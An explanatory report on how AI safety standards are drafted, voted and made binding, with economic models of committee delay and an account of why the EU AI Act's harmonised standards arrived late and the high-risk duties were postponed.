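# Designing AI safety standards that anticipate governance failures before deployment

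## What is a technical standard, and how does it come to bind an AI developer?

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation. Industry has long relied on standards for screw threads, plug sockets and pressure vessels, but standards for artificial intelligence are much newer. Laws on AI tend to state broad duties, such as managing risk or ensuring human oversight, and leave the detail to standards, which set out steps that a developer can follow and an auditor can check. Many of these duties apply before a system goes on the market, so the people who draft AI safety standards have to work out in advance how the rules and institutions around a system could fail.

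The main effort of this kind supports the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those in medical devices or education. These duties are loosely worded. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, give two examples: people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and its data must have "appropriate statistical properties". The Act does not specify either phrase further. One developer could read "effectively" as requiring a stop button, another a monthly review meeting, and a third a warning in the manual. The EU has mostly left it to standards bodies to decide which of these is enough.

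### Who writes standards

The European Union's standardisation regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous use, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". This definition excludes a company's own safety policy, which no recognised body has adopted, and a statute, which people have to obey.

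The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) dominate international standard-setting. Their members are national standards bodies. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 drafts the international standards on AI. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the European Commission, experts who want to work in JTC 21 apply through their national standards body.

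The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes standards without going through national delegations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency. Its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that people often discuss alongside standards, although no committee of countries voted on it.

### Terms, management systems, products and tests

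Some standards only define terms, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for basic AI concepts. Such definitions determine which systems and harms later documents cover.

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and the impact of its systems on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what it finds. The standard does not set how accurate or safe a particular system must be. The European Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and requested a separate European standard. For example, ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about the organisation's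 own business goals, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

Product standards set requirements for the product itself. IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines measurable levels of transparency for users, auditors and the public. One requirement is a function that lets users request a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done. Pouget and Zuhdi find this detail encouraging but note that the levels are not linked to a risk assessment, so a developer cannot tell which one a given product needs, and that researchers still disagree about what makes an explanation good.

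Finally, a test standard describes how to measure something. ISO/IEC TS 4213 does this for the performance of machine-learning classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A measurement method does not by itself set a passing score. AI has very little as precise as the specification that Pouget and Zuhdi describe, which the European Commission adopted for tests that diagnose HIV or the COVID-19 virus. It sets the number of experiments, who must carry them out, which metrics to record and what thresholds the test must exceed.

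Conformity assessment is the process of checking whether a system or organisation meets stated requirements. The developer, a customer or an independent body can do it, and an independent body can issue a certificate. The standard determines what the certificate covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, covers the organisation's processes, not the behaviour of its models. Standards can also affect who does the checking. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, most providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products assess their own systems. Providers of biometric identification systems may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they must use an outside body.

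### From proposal to publication

The rulebook of ISO/IEC (2026) divides the making of an international standard into stages. A committee may begin with an optional preliminary stage for subjects that are not yet mature, where an item lapses if it does not advance within 24 months. The formal process starts with a new work item proposal. The committee's participating members (P-members), which are the national bodies committed to active work in it, normally have 12 weeks to vote. To pass, the proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, and at least four of them (five in larger committees) must also supply experts.

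Those experts form a working group and write a working draft. They serve in a personal capacity, not as official representatives of their countries. Once they reach consensus, the text goes to the whole committee as a committee draft, and national bodies get eight to 16 weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment.

The chair then judges whether the committee has reached consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement in which no important group with a stake in the matter maintains its opposition on a substantive issue. The committee must also have tried to hear every side and settle conflicting arguments. Unanimity is not necessary. A party that maintains its opposition has a right to be heard and can appeal, but it has no veto. The chair may record the objection and proceed.

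The draft then goes to the enquiry stage, where all national bodies vote over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. The second condition gives weight to countries that took no part in the drafting. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 24 for and six against. The draft would pass on their votes alone, with 80% in favour and 20% against. But if ten other countries also vote and five of them object, 11 of the 40 votes are negative, or 27.5%, and the draft fails.

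After the enquiry, the working group deals with the comments. If it makes no technical changes, an approved draft can go straight to publication. Otherwise the revised text usually returns as a final draft for a six-week vote under the same two conditions. At their default lengths, the votes and the comment period add up to 38 weeks, not counting drafting time. A project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months is cancelled automatically, unless it gets an extension, which is allowed once and for up to 12 months.

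A European standard written for a law starts with a request from the European Commission that sets the content and a deadline. The standards bodies have one month to say whether they accept. A technical committee then drafts the text, and its chair judges whether there is consensus, much as an ISO committee chair does. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) provide for a 12-week public enquiry, which includes both comments and a vote, and then an eight-week formal vote. If the enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes, it may skip the formal vote.

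The pass marks for both votes depend on which organisation leads the project:

| Organisation | Share of votes cast | Weighted condition |
|---|---|---|
| CEN | at least 55% in favour | countries in favour hold at least 65% of the population of all countries voting |
| CENELEC | simple majority in favour | at least 71% of weighted votes in favour |

In CEN, then, a few populous countries can block a draft that most members support. CEN's *Voting policy* also requires two counts for standards that the Commission has requested, one of all members' votes and one of the votes of a narrower class called "Blue-type" members. If the two results still differ after discussion, the Blue-type members decide. CEN introduced this rule to comply with a 2022 change in EU law, which reserves decisions on requested standards to the national bodies that EU rules recognise.

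Approval has a stronger effect in Europe than at ISO. National bodies may adopt an ISO standard, but they must publish or endorse an approved European standard as an identical national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

In both systems, the enquiry is in practice the last ordinary chance to fix a requirement that will not work, because the technical text can almost never change once the final vote opens. ISO/IEC allow no technical changes to an approved final draft and hold comments for the next review. CEN-CENELEC permit limited changes in exceptional cases, to avoid publishing a deficient standard.

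### How a voluntary document comes to bind

The most formal way a standard comes to bind a developer is through legislation. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission assesses whether the finished standard satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This step, known as citation, gives the standard its legal force. Under *Article 40* of the EU's AI Act, a system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The Commission says this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system's compliance must show that it does not comply.

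Developers can ignore JTC 21's standard and demonstrate compliance in some other way, but few will want to. A company that does so has to persuade a regulator that its reading of "effective" oversight is right, without knowing what the regulator will accept, while a competitor that follows the standard can cite the relevant clause.

However, the presumption of conformity covers only what the standard itself covers. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Spanish trade outlet Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) that the Commission announced the first citation, of EN 18286:2026 on quality management, on 19 October 2026. A provider that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that a human can oversee its system. Some documents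 from the same committee give no presumption of conformity. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes one of these, a draft technical report that explains how the standards fit together and contains no requirements.

The European Union's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024) allows the Commission to write its own technical requirements, known as common specifications, if the standards bodies turn down a request or in certain other cases where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. Following these specifications also brings a presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. So far the Commission has preferred to wait for the standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists their late preparation among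 the reasons for the change.

Standards can also bind developers through private contracts, without legislation. A hospital buying a diagnostic system can write a standard into the tender and the contract, so that a supplier that ignores it loses the sale or breaches the contract. Insurers can do much the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that underwriters consider which standards a customer has passed an audit against. It also recommends that reinsurers, who insure the insurers, encourage underwriters to treat certain standards as a sign of lower risk and possibly as a minimum for cover, and that governments recognise effective private standards in procurement. Insurers set a precedent in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to manage the new hazards of electricity.

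For AI, this is still mostly a plan. Trout and colleagues find that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight) comes from existing policies whose prices don't account for it. In one survey they cite, nearly half of the underwriters asked at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. An insurer who asked for an audit report would at least know whether a given customer managed the risk adequately.

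Someone injured by an AI system may also sue the developer for negligence, and in common-law countries the court will ask whether the developer took reasonable care. A published standard is useful evidence on that point. The claimant can argue that a careful company would have followed the standard, and the developer can argue that it did, but neither argument is conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tug owner liable after two tugs without working radio receivers missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a gale. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what care demands. An AI developer that follows a weak standard could be held liable for the same reason.

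### Governance failure and model failure

A governance failure is a failure of the rules or institutions around an AI system, such as a duty that no one is responsible for, a test that does not measure the risk, or a check that comes too late. A model failure occurs when the system itself gives wrong outputs or behaves in ways its designers did not intend.

An AI system can perform as promised and have the human overseer the rules require, yet leave that person unable to correct its mistakes in time. Suppose a city uses an AI system to stop housing benefit payments that look fraudulent. The supplier promised that 19 of every 20 payments it stops would be fraudulent, and the system delivers exactly that. The city has named an official to oversee it, as the rules require, so that someone can restore the payments stopped by mistake. But the system stops payments at midnight, the official sees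 the list at nine, and the screen has no control for releasing a payment. The official has to file a request with the supplier, which takes ten days, and by then the tenant's rent is overdue.

Nothing is wrong with the model here, so retraining it would not help, and it would get a perfect score on an accuracy test. The system would also meet a standard that only required a person to be assigned to oversee it. A better standard would require that the overseer have the power to hold any decision before it takes effect, and that an auditor watch the overseer do it.

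Rules for the most capable models already address part of this problem. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment in the voluntary code for general-purpose AI models. Providers that sign up must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities adequate staff, money, information and computing power. This second requirement matters more for the benefits office, where the official had the title but none of the means to do the job.

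### Why the moment before deployment matters

Changes are easiest to make before anybody depends on the system. Before launch, the city could fix its problem with a small design change, such as a one-day hold on every stopped payment and a release button. A year later, the same fix might mean renegotiating the supplier's contract, retraining staff and altering the payment schedule, and some tenants would already have lost their homes.

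Evidence is also most limited at that stage. Engineers can break conventional software into parts, check each part and then check the combination. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that this does not carry over to machine learning because nobody designs the internal workings by hand, so assessors must rely on tests, which are a poor guide to situations they did not include. They note that IEC 61508-3, the functional safety standard for software, recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems largely for this reason. Drafters must either write early with partial knowledge or wait for more experience, by which time changes are harder to make.

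The shortage is less severe for governance than for models, though. An auditor could find out in an afternoon whether the official in the benefits office can release a payment, while nobody can say before launch how a model will respond to every input.

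## Why do standards take years to agree?

Even a requirement that an auditor could check in an afternoon can take years to agree on. The fixed comment and voting periods add up to less than a year, but drafting a European standard takes more than two and a half years even when no law depends on it. Economists attribute some of the remaining time to participants often having a financial stake in which draft wins, and to a consensus rule that lets each side hold out in the hope that the other gives up first.

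### How long standards take

At a hearing in the European Parliament in March 2026, speakers put the average time to develop a European standard at eight years. CEN and CENELEC, in *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026), replied that the average is 6.1 years. That figure covers harmonised standards only, and it runs from the preparation of the Commission's request to citation in the Official Journal. Slides in the Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025) divide it into phases and compare it with estimates from before the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation:

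| Phase | Before the regulation (years) | 2024 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission prepares and adopts the request | 0.8 to 1 | 1.7 |
| Standards bodies accept it | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Drafting | 2.9 to 5 | 3.1 |
| Standards bodies submit the finished standard | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Commission cites it | no data | 0.9 |
| Total | 9.5 to 11.8 | 6.1 |

Most of the time saved came from one administrative step. The standards bodies used to take more than five years to send a finished standard to the Commission, and now they take a few months. Drafting, where the negotiation happens, still takes slightly longer than the lower of the two earlier estimates.

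The average also combines two kinds of harmonised standard with different drafting times. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* reports that standards European committees wrote from scratch took 3.1 years to draft in 2024, while those that built on ISO or IEC work took 4.4. If the other phases stayed the same, the second kind would take 7.4 years in all, close to the eight that the two bodies disputed.

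In October 2026 the European Commission proposed new rules to cut the average time to set a standard to four years (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). If drafting still took 3.1 years, the rest of the process would have to fit into 11 months instead of the current three years.

International standards bodies have become faster. The IEC took 87 months on average to develop a standard in 1991, according to an annual report that the economists Farrell and Simcoe (2009) cite in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*. ISO's average fell from 4.2 years in 2001 to 2.7 in 2009, the agricultural trade outlet WATTAgNet reported.

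### A war of attrition

Suppose a committee is writing a standard for human oversight, and two camps each want it to require what their own product already does. One product holds every decision for a day before it takes effect, and the other relies on an alarm and a stop button. Both camps would rather have either standard than none. A camp gains W if the committee adopts its draft, and a smaller amount, L, if the committee adopts the other draft, because it then has to redesign its product.

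The winner could pay the loser to agree, but standards bodies discourage this. Farrell and Simcoe explain that such payments could break competition law and would encourage companies to submit weak proposals just to be bought off. If the camps can't find a compromise either, each can only keep objecting until one gives in. Economists call this a war of attrition, and Farrell and Saloner first applied the idea to standards committees in 1988.

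How long a standoff over a standard lasts depends on how each camp weighs giving in now against holding out a little longer. A camp receives a payoff of L if it gives in and W if the other camp gives in first. Holding out delays L, which loses the camp rL per year if it discounts the future at a rate r. If the other camp gives in at a rate of h per year, the chance of getting W instead of L is worth h(W − L) per year.

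If waiting cost more than it was worth, the camp would concede at once. If it cost less, the camp would never concede. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both camps behave alike and neither knows when the other will give in, the two amounts must be equal:

rL = h(W − L), so h = rL/(W − L)

Either camp can end the contest, so it ends at a rate of 2h, and the average delay is 1/(2h).

With a discount rate of 10% a year (r = 0.1), W = 10 and L = 8, each camp loses 0.8 a year by waiting and would get 2 more by winning than by conceding. Each therefore concedes at a rate of 0.4 a year, and the contest lasts 1.25 years on average. If W = 12 and L = 6, each camp loses 0.6 a year by waiting and would get 6 more by winning. The rate falls to 0.1 and the average delay rises to five years, with about one contest in seven lasting more than ten. The standard is worth 18 to the two camps together in both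 cases, so the longer delay comes from the more unequal split between winner and loser.

The camps gain nothing from waiting. Each is indifferent between holding out and conceding, so at the start it can expect no more than L. In the second case, that is 6 each. Tossing a coin on the first day would have given them 9 each on average, so the delay loses a third of the standard's value.

Real committees differ from this model in important ways. A lone objector has no veto, so only a group with enough votes to defeat the draft can hold out. Many standards also contain options that let both sides keep part of what they want.

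In the model, both camps lose something for every year without a standard. With safety standards, however, a company may also save money while no one requires it to do anything, which makes the delay longer. If each camp in the first case saved 0.4 a year this way, its net yearly loss would halve and the average delay would double to 2.5 years. If the saving reached 0.8 a year, neither camp would have any reason to concede.

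### When waiting selects the better draft

A coin toss looks less attractive if one draft is better than the other. Farrell and Simcoe (2012) assume that each camp privately knows how good its own draft is, and that the payoffs W and L scale with the quality of whichever draft wins. A camp with a good draft has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer, and in the symmetric equilibrium the better draft always wins.

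How long the committee waits depends on what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, which is the difference between the winner's and loser's payoffs as a share of the loser's payoff, or (W − L)/L. It is 0.25 in the first example above and 1 in the second. The committee finds the better draft almost immediately when vested interest is close to zero, but it can wait years to learn very little when vested interest is high, especially if both drafts are good and differ only slightly.

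Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral party that cannot judge the drafts but can end the contest by picking one at random. This party should wait only while the contest weeds out poor drafts fast enough to justify the delay. Their test compares the draft whose sponsor is about to concede with the average of all drafts at least that good. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the average is more than 1 + v times as good as that draft, where v is vested interest.

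For example, suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and r is again 0.1. With v = 0.25, the neutral party should wait about 18 months. By then, any camp whose draft has a quality below two-thirds would have conceded, leaving one contest in nine undecided. With v = 1, it should step in after about 14 months, when only camps with drafts below one-third have conceded, and it would have to decide four contests in nine. The stronger the vested interest, the sooner it should step in. But if vested interest is low and a few drafts are far better than the rest, Farrell and Simcoe find that it should never intervene.

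They suggest that this role could be filled by a government agency that sets a deadline and accepts the industry's choice if it arrives in time, by committee members who have no stake in the outcome and hold the deciding votes, or by a customer large enough to settle the matter by adopting one of the drafts. The Commission's power to write common specifications resembles the first option.

The better draft wins in this model because a camp's patience is assumed to depend only on the quality of its draft. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard soon, which would favour large firms' proposals. A large AI developer could outlast a start-up that had proposed a better oversight clause because it can afford to wait. The model also counts only the camps' payoffs, so it leaves out the loss to a tenant whose housing benefit is stopped because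 of a weak standard.

### Evidence from the internet's standards committees

Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2010 draft, published 2012) tested whether commercial rivalry slows committees down. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Most of its early members were academic and government researchers. As the internet became commercial, the private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001.

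Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and counted the days between the first and last versions of each. He measured commercial interest with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of organisations on a group's mailing list in the year before a draft arrived that had .com or .net addresses.

Commercially important technology may also be more complicated, which could slow a committee down even without rivalry. Simcoe therefore compared the IETF's standards with its informational and experimental documents, which go through the same procedure, often in the same working groups, but do not receive the IETF's endorsement. No one has to comply with these documents, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Complexity or a slow chair should delay both kinds of document, while rivalry should delay only the standards.

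He found that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation delayed a standard by 7.8 days relative to the comparison documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of roughly eight months. The estimate falls to 5.4 days when he compares only documents from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 when he corrects for the possibility that contested drafts switched from one track to the other. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer, again relative to the comparison documents, perhaps because those authors had less to offer in a bargain.

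Rivalry was probably not the main reason for the slowdown. The average time for standards grew by 49 days with each year of submission, but the time for the comparison documents also grew, by 31 days a year. If companies really had nothing to fight over in those documents, something other than rivalry caused more than half of the trend in standards.

The study has other limits. Simcoe could not assign companies to working groups at random, and his main estimates leave out the roughly 40% of drafts that the IETF never published. He also could not tell whether the slower standards were better, so some of the delay may have been worthwhile. The results may not apply to safety standards either. Internet protocols are compatibility standards, which every participant needs in some form, whereas some participants would prefer to have no safety standard.

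### Delays that have nothing to do with rivalry

Drafting depends on a small number of people, and the standards bodies mostly do not pay them. WATTAgNet reported that at ISO, most of the cost falls on the national members that manage each project and the businesses that send experts. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium-sized or large company spends $50,000 a year on salary, travel and fees for each standards body it takes part in. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) adds that the technical experts are ageing, and that small firms and civil society groups often lack the money and skills to take part effectively. This shortage can also worsen the rivalry, because the companies most willing to pay to take part are often those with the most to gain from a particular draft.

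AI committees also have to write requirements for problems that researchers have not solved. In a newsletter post on the delays to the AI Act's standards, Adam Leon Smith points out that the regulator has requested standards in areas with no state of the art. If no one knows how to measure whether a person can oversee a system effectively, the committee will still lack a test even after one camp gives in. Standards in established fields can also face long delays. Smith notes that the revision of the European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade.

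Then there is legal review. Consultants check draft harmonised standards against the law on the Commission's behalf, and their comments can send a draft back for more work. CEN and CENELEC's figures for 2024 give an idea of the cost:

| Origin of the standard | Drafting time, harmonised (years) | Drafting time, not harmonised (years) |
|---|---|---|
| European committees | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| ISO or IEC work | 4.4 | 2.7 |

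Harmonised standards take longer than other standards, by about six months for European texts and 21 months for international ones. CEN and CENELEC attribute the delay to the extra checks. But a harmonised standard also carries more legal weight, which gives companies more reason to fight over it, and the figures cannot separate the two effects. The European Commission attributes part of the delay to recurring quality problems in the drafts. It considers the checks necessary because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

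A deadline or a neutral vote can end a stalemate between two finished drafts, but a committee that lacks a test method still has to develop one. A standard rushed to meet a deadline may just spend longer in legal review.

### Standards and the pace of AI

Harmonised standards take an average of 6.1 years from the start of work to citation by the Commission. At that pace, work on a standard cited in December 2026 would have begun in late 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Work on an ordinary European standard published the same month, after 2.6 years of drafting, would have begun in spring 2024, a few months before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

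Some requirements stay useful longer than others when AI systems change during drafting. A test score or a list of known attacks can be out of date before the final vote, but a rule that the overseer must have the power to stop a decision applies whichever model made it. Even that rule may need rewriting if its drafters imagined an official reviewing a list each morning and the system is now an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour.

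In a war of attrition, rapid progress should make committees agree faster. If a standard loses value every year, delay hurts the camps more, just as it would under a higher discount rate. Raising the discount rate r from 0.1 to 0.4 would shorten the five-year contest above to 1.25 years. Farrell and Simcoe's analysis implies that the camps would be no better off, because they would lose the same share of the standard's value in less time.

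Simcoe found that rivalry delayed internet standards most in the areas where innovation was fastest, such as applications. He explains that new protocols there threatened the profits and past investments of companies with their own technology. Rapid innovation seems to have increased what companies could gain or lose from the choice of standard by more than it increased the harm from waiting. AI developers that have built products around their own methods of testing and oversight are in a similar position.

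The internet's engineers implemented drafts while they were still writing them, which helped them standardise a fast-moving technology quickly. Working code soon exposed mistakes, and engineers could use a protocol before its final approval. But, as Simcoe notes, many of the key protocols date from before the internet's rapid commercialisation. The IETF kept its open drafts afterwards and still slowed down. Standards first submitted in 1993 took 490 days on average, and those from 2001 took 1,002.

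The average fell to 703 days for drafts from 2003, but more recent figures are higher. In a sample of documents from 2018 published by the RFC Editor, the average was three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group. *Making an RFC in Today's IETF* (Huston, 2024) reports that in February 2024, current drafts had been in the IETF's repository for an average of 825 days, although many of those will never become standards.

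Implementing drafts early made the IETF's delays less harmful, although it did not stop the IETF from slowing down. AI developers could do the same by trying out a draft oversight clause on a real product, but they would learn more slowly because it may take months to find out whether a human overseer catches a rare mistake. Engineers can see within minutes whether two programs exchange data correctly.

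## Why did Europe's AI standards miss the law's deadline?

In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act and wanted them by April 2025. That would have given companies more than a year to apply them before the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. By then, the Commission had not cited any of the standards. The duties did not take effect that day because a law postponing them had come into force six days earlier.

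### Ten subjects in 23 months

The European Commission released its *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) for comment in December 2022. It adopted the final request, M/593, on 22 May 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act. The request covered ten subjects, eight of which concern the AI system itself: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are the provider's quality management and conformity assessment. Slides from CEN and CENELEC in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) give the original deadline as April 2025, 23 months after the request.

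CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission about "significant delays" in September 2024. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found basic problems. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who was looking into how open the process was, that the main ones concerned the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

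In April 2025, the month the standards were due, none of the requested drafts had reached public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) expected them to reach that stage one after another over the summer (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8*, 2025). The standards bodies told Euronews that the work would run into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025). Sven Stevenson of the Dutch data protection authority had warned in December 2024 that time was starting to run out.

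The Commission replaced its request on 23 June 2025. The new version, M/613, kept the same ten subjects but referred to the final text of the Act, which had become law in 2024. It also required progress reports every three months. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission justified a new deadline by citing the delays and describing the subjects as "technically complex and novel". But the new deadline was 31 August 2025, only ten weeks away, and the standards bodies had already said publicly that they would need until 2026.

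By September, according to their slides for the Council, CEN and CENELEC were working to a new deadline of August 2026, a year later than the one in the Commission's decision. They expected the first standards to arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Even if everything went to plan, companies would get the first standards at about the time they had to comply with the law, or later.

### The October 2025 package

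The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their standards work, met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the development of the AI standards. Two weeks earlier, they had postponed the registration of new AI projects not directly linked to the Commission's request. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

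As one measure, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing these drafts would then receive them "for information and final comments".

The other measure shortened the end of the process. Under the package, a draft that passes its enquiry can be published without a formal vote, even if members have asked for technical changes. JTC 21 leaves their comments for the next version, which it is supposed to start preparing immediately. This saves the eight weeks of the formal vote and the time needed to settle the comments.

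Suppose a draft on human oversight requires a provider to name an overseer but not to give that person the ability to stop a decision. A national body likes the rest of the draft, so it votes in favour and points out the gap in a comment. Under the normal rules, the working group could add the missing requirement before publication, but under the package the standard would be published without it. If the Commission then cited the standard without a restriction, a provider could rely on it even though its overseer had no way to release a tenant's payment.

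A national body that wants its comment settled first therefore has a reason to vote against even a draft it mostly supports. The shortcut works best when members have few serious objections, which is also when the normal procedure is quickest.

Some experts in the working groups objected to the boards' decisions. ETUC reported their "concerns" in November without listing them. It added that the chair of JTC 21 had worked with the project leaders and the working group heads on an implementation plan that took the concerns into account. CEN and CENELEC defended the package as temporary. They pointed out that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders.

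This answers the concern that a small group would write the standards in private. It is a less convincing answer to the concern about comments, because people can take part in an enquiry without affecting the version that companies will use first.

The Commission supported the package. ETUC reported that Commission representatives at JTC 21's November meeting in Copenhagen blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. They also said the Commission would assess each requested standard before its public enquiry, so that drafters would learn about legal problems while they could still change the text. The committee adopted a new calendar with strict time limits for settling comments.

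### How the first standard got through

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first of the requested standards to reach a public enquiry. It specifies how providers should set up and run the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. The working group had dealt with one round of comments before the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes internal committee ballots in June on two drafts, both of which drew a substantial number of comments. The group agreed unanimously on the text on 14 October 2025, the day the technical boards began their meeting.

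The enquiry closed in late January 2026, and the draft failed. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), too few national members voted in favour, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments.

A unanimous working group can lose a vote like this because the national bodies that vote may have consulted people who never attended a drafting meeting. The October package may also have led some members to vote no so that the group had to address their comments, although ETUC does not give the reasons for the votes.

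The project editor proposed an answer to every comment, and members could ask the group to reconsider answers they disliked. The group set aside five days in London, from 2 to 6 March, for these requests. It could not realistically have discussed all 1,288 comments in that time, because five eight-hour days would have allowed less than two minutes for each.

The revised draft then went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's citation to 14 October 2026, exactly a year after the working group's unanimous agreement and five days before the Commission announced it.

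The standard's subject did not change after the failed vote. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the published text in much the same terms as the draft: requirements and guidance for quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. It does not list any revisions. The members rejected the draft in January and approved the standard in June, which suggests that the revisions satisfied at least some of the objectors. Others may have decided that an imperfect standard was better than none with the August date so close.

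The extra round took less than five months, from the end of the enquiry to the end of the formal vote. If a few more countries had voted in favour in January, CEN and CENELEC could have published the draft unchanged and left the 1,288 comments for the next version.

### The law moved instead

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems until the necessary support, including harmonised standards, was available. This would have spared companies from complying without a standard to follow.

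The Commission's proposal would also have made delay more attractive. In the war of attrition described earlier, a company that saves money while there is no standard has less reason to give in. Under the proposal, that saving would have included the whole cost of complying with the high-risk duties, at least until any final date set in the law. The committee writing the standards would have helped to decide when its own members had to obey the Act.

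Parliament and the Council settled on fixed dates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026, treats two groups of high-risk systems differently:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

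Late standards were only part of the reason. The regulation also cites delays in guidance and common specifications, and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the Act. Even if the standards had been complete in August 2026, some countries would not have had an authority ready to check whether companies followed them.

The postponement also affects systems sold after the high-risk duties begin. A high-risk system already on the market by then has to meet them only if its design changes significantly, and the amended law makes clear that this exemption covers later units of the same model. A company that sells its first unit of a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that system to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

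Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. If the city in the earlier example had bought its benefits system before December 2027, the supplier could wait until August 2030 to give the official a way to release payments. The standard would come after these systems were already in use.

The regulation does not amend Article 41, so the Commission can still write common specifications under the same conditions. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any, but that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. It would reconsider if the finished standards did not satisfy the law.

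The amended Act also keeps a rule that can stop some manufacturers from assessing their own products when the set of standards is incomplete. Certain product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. For a product containing high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the system. If only the cybersecurity standard were missing in August 2028, and no common specification covered the gap, the manufacturer would have to pay an outside body to assess the product.

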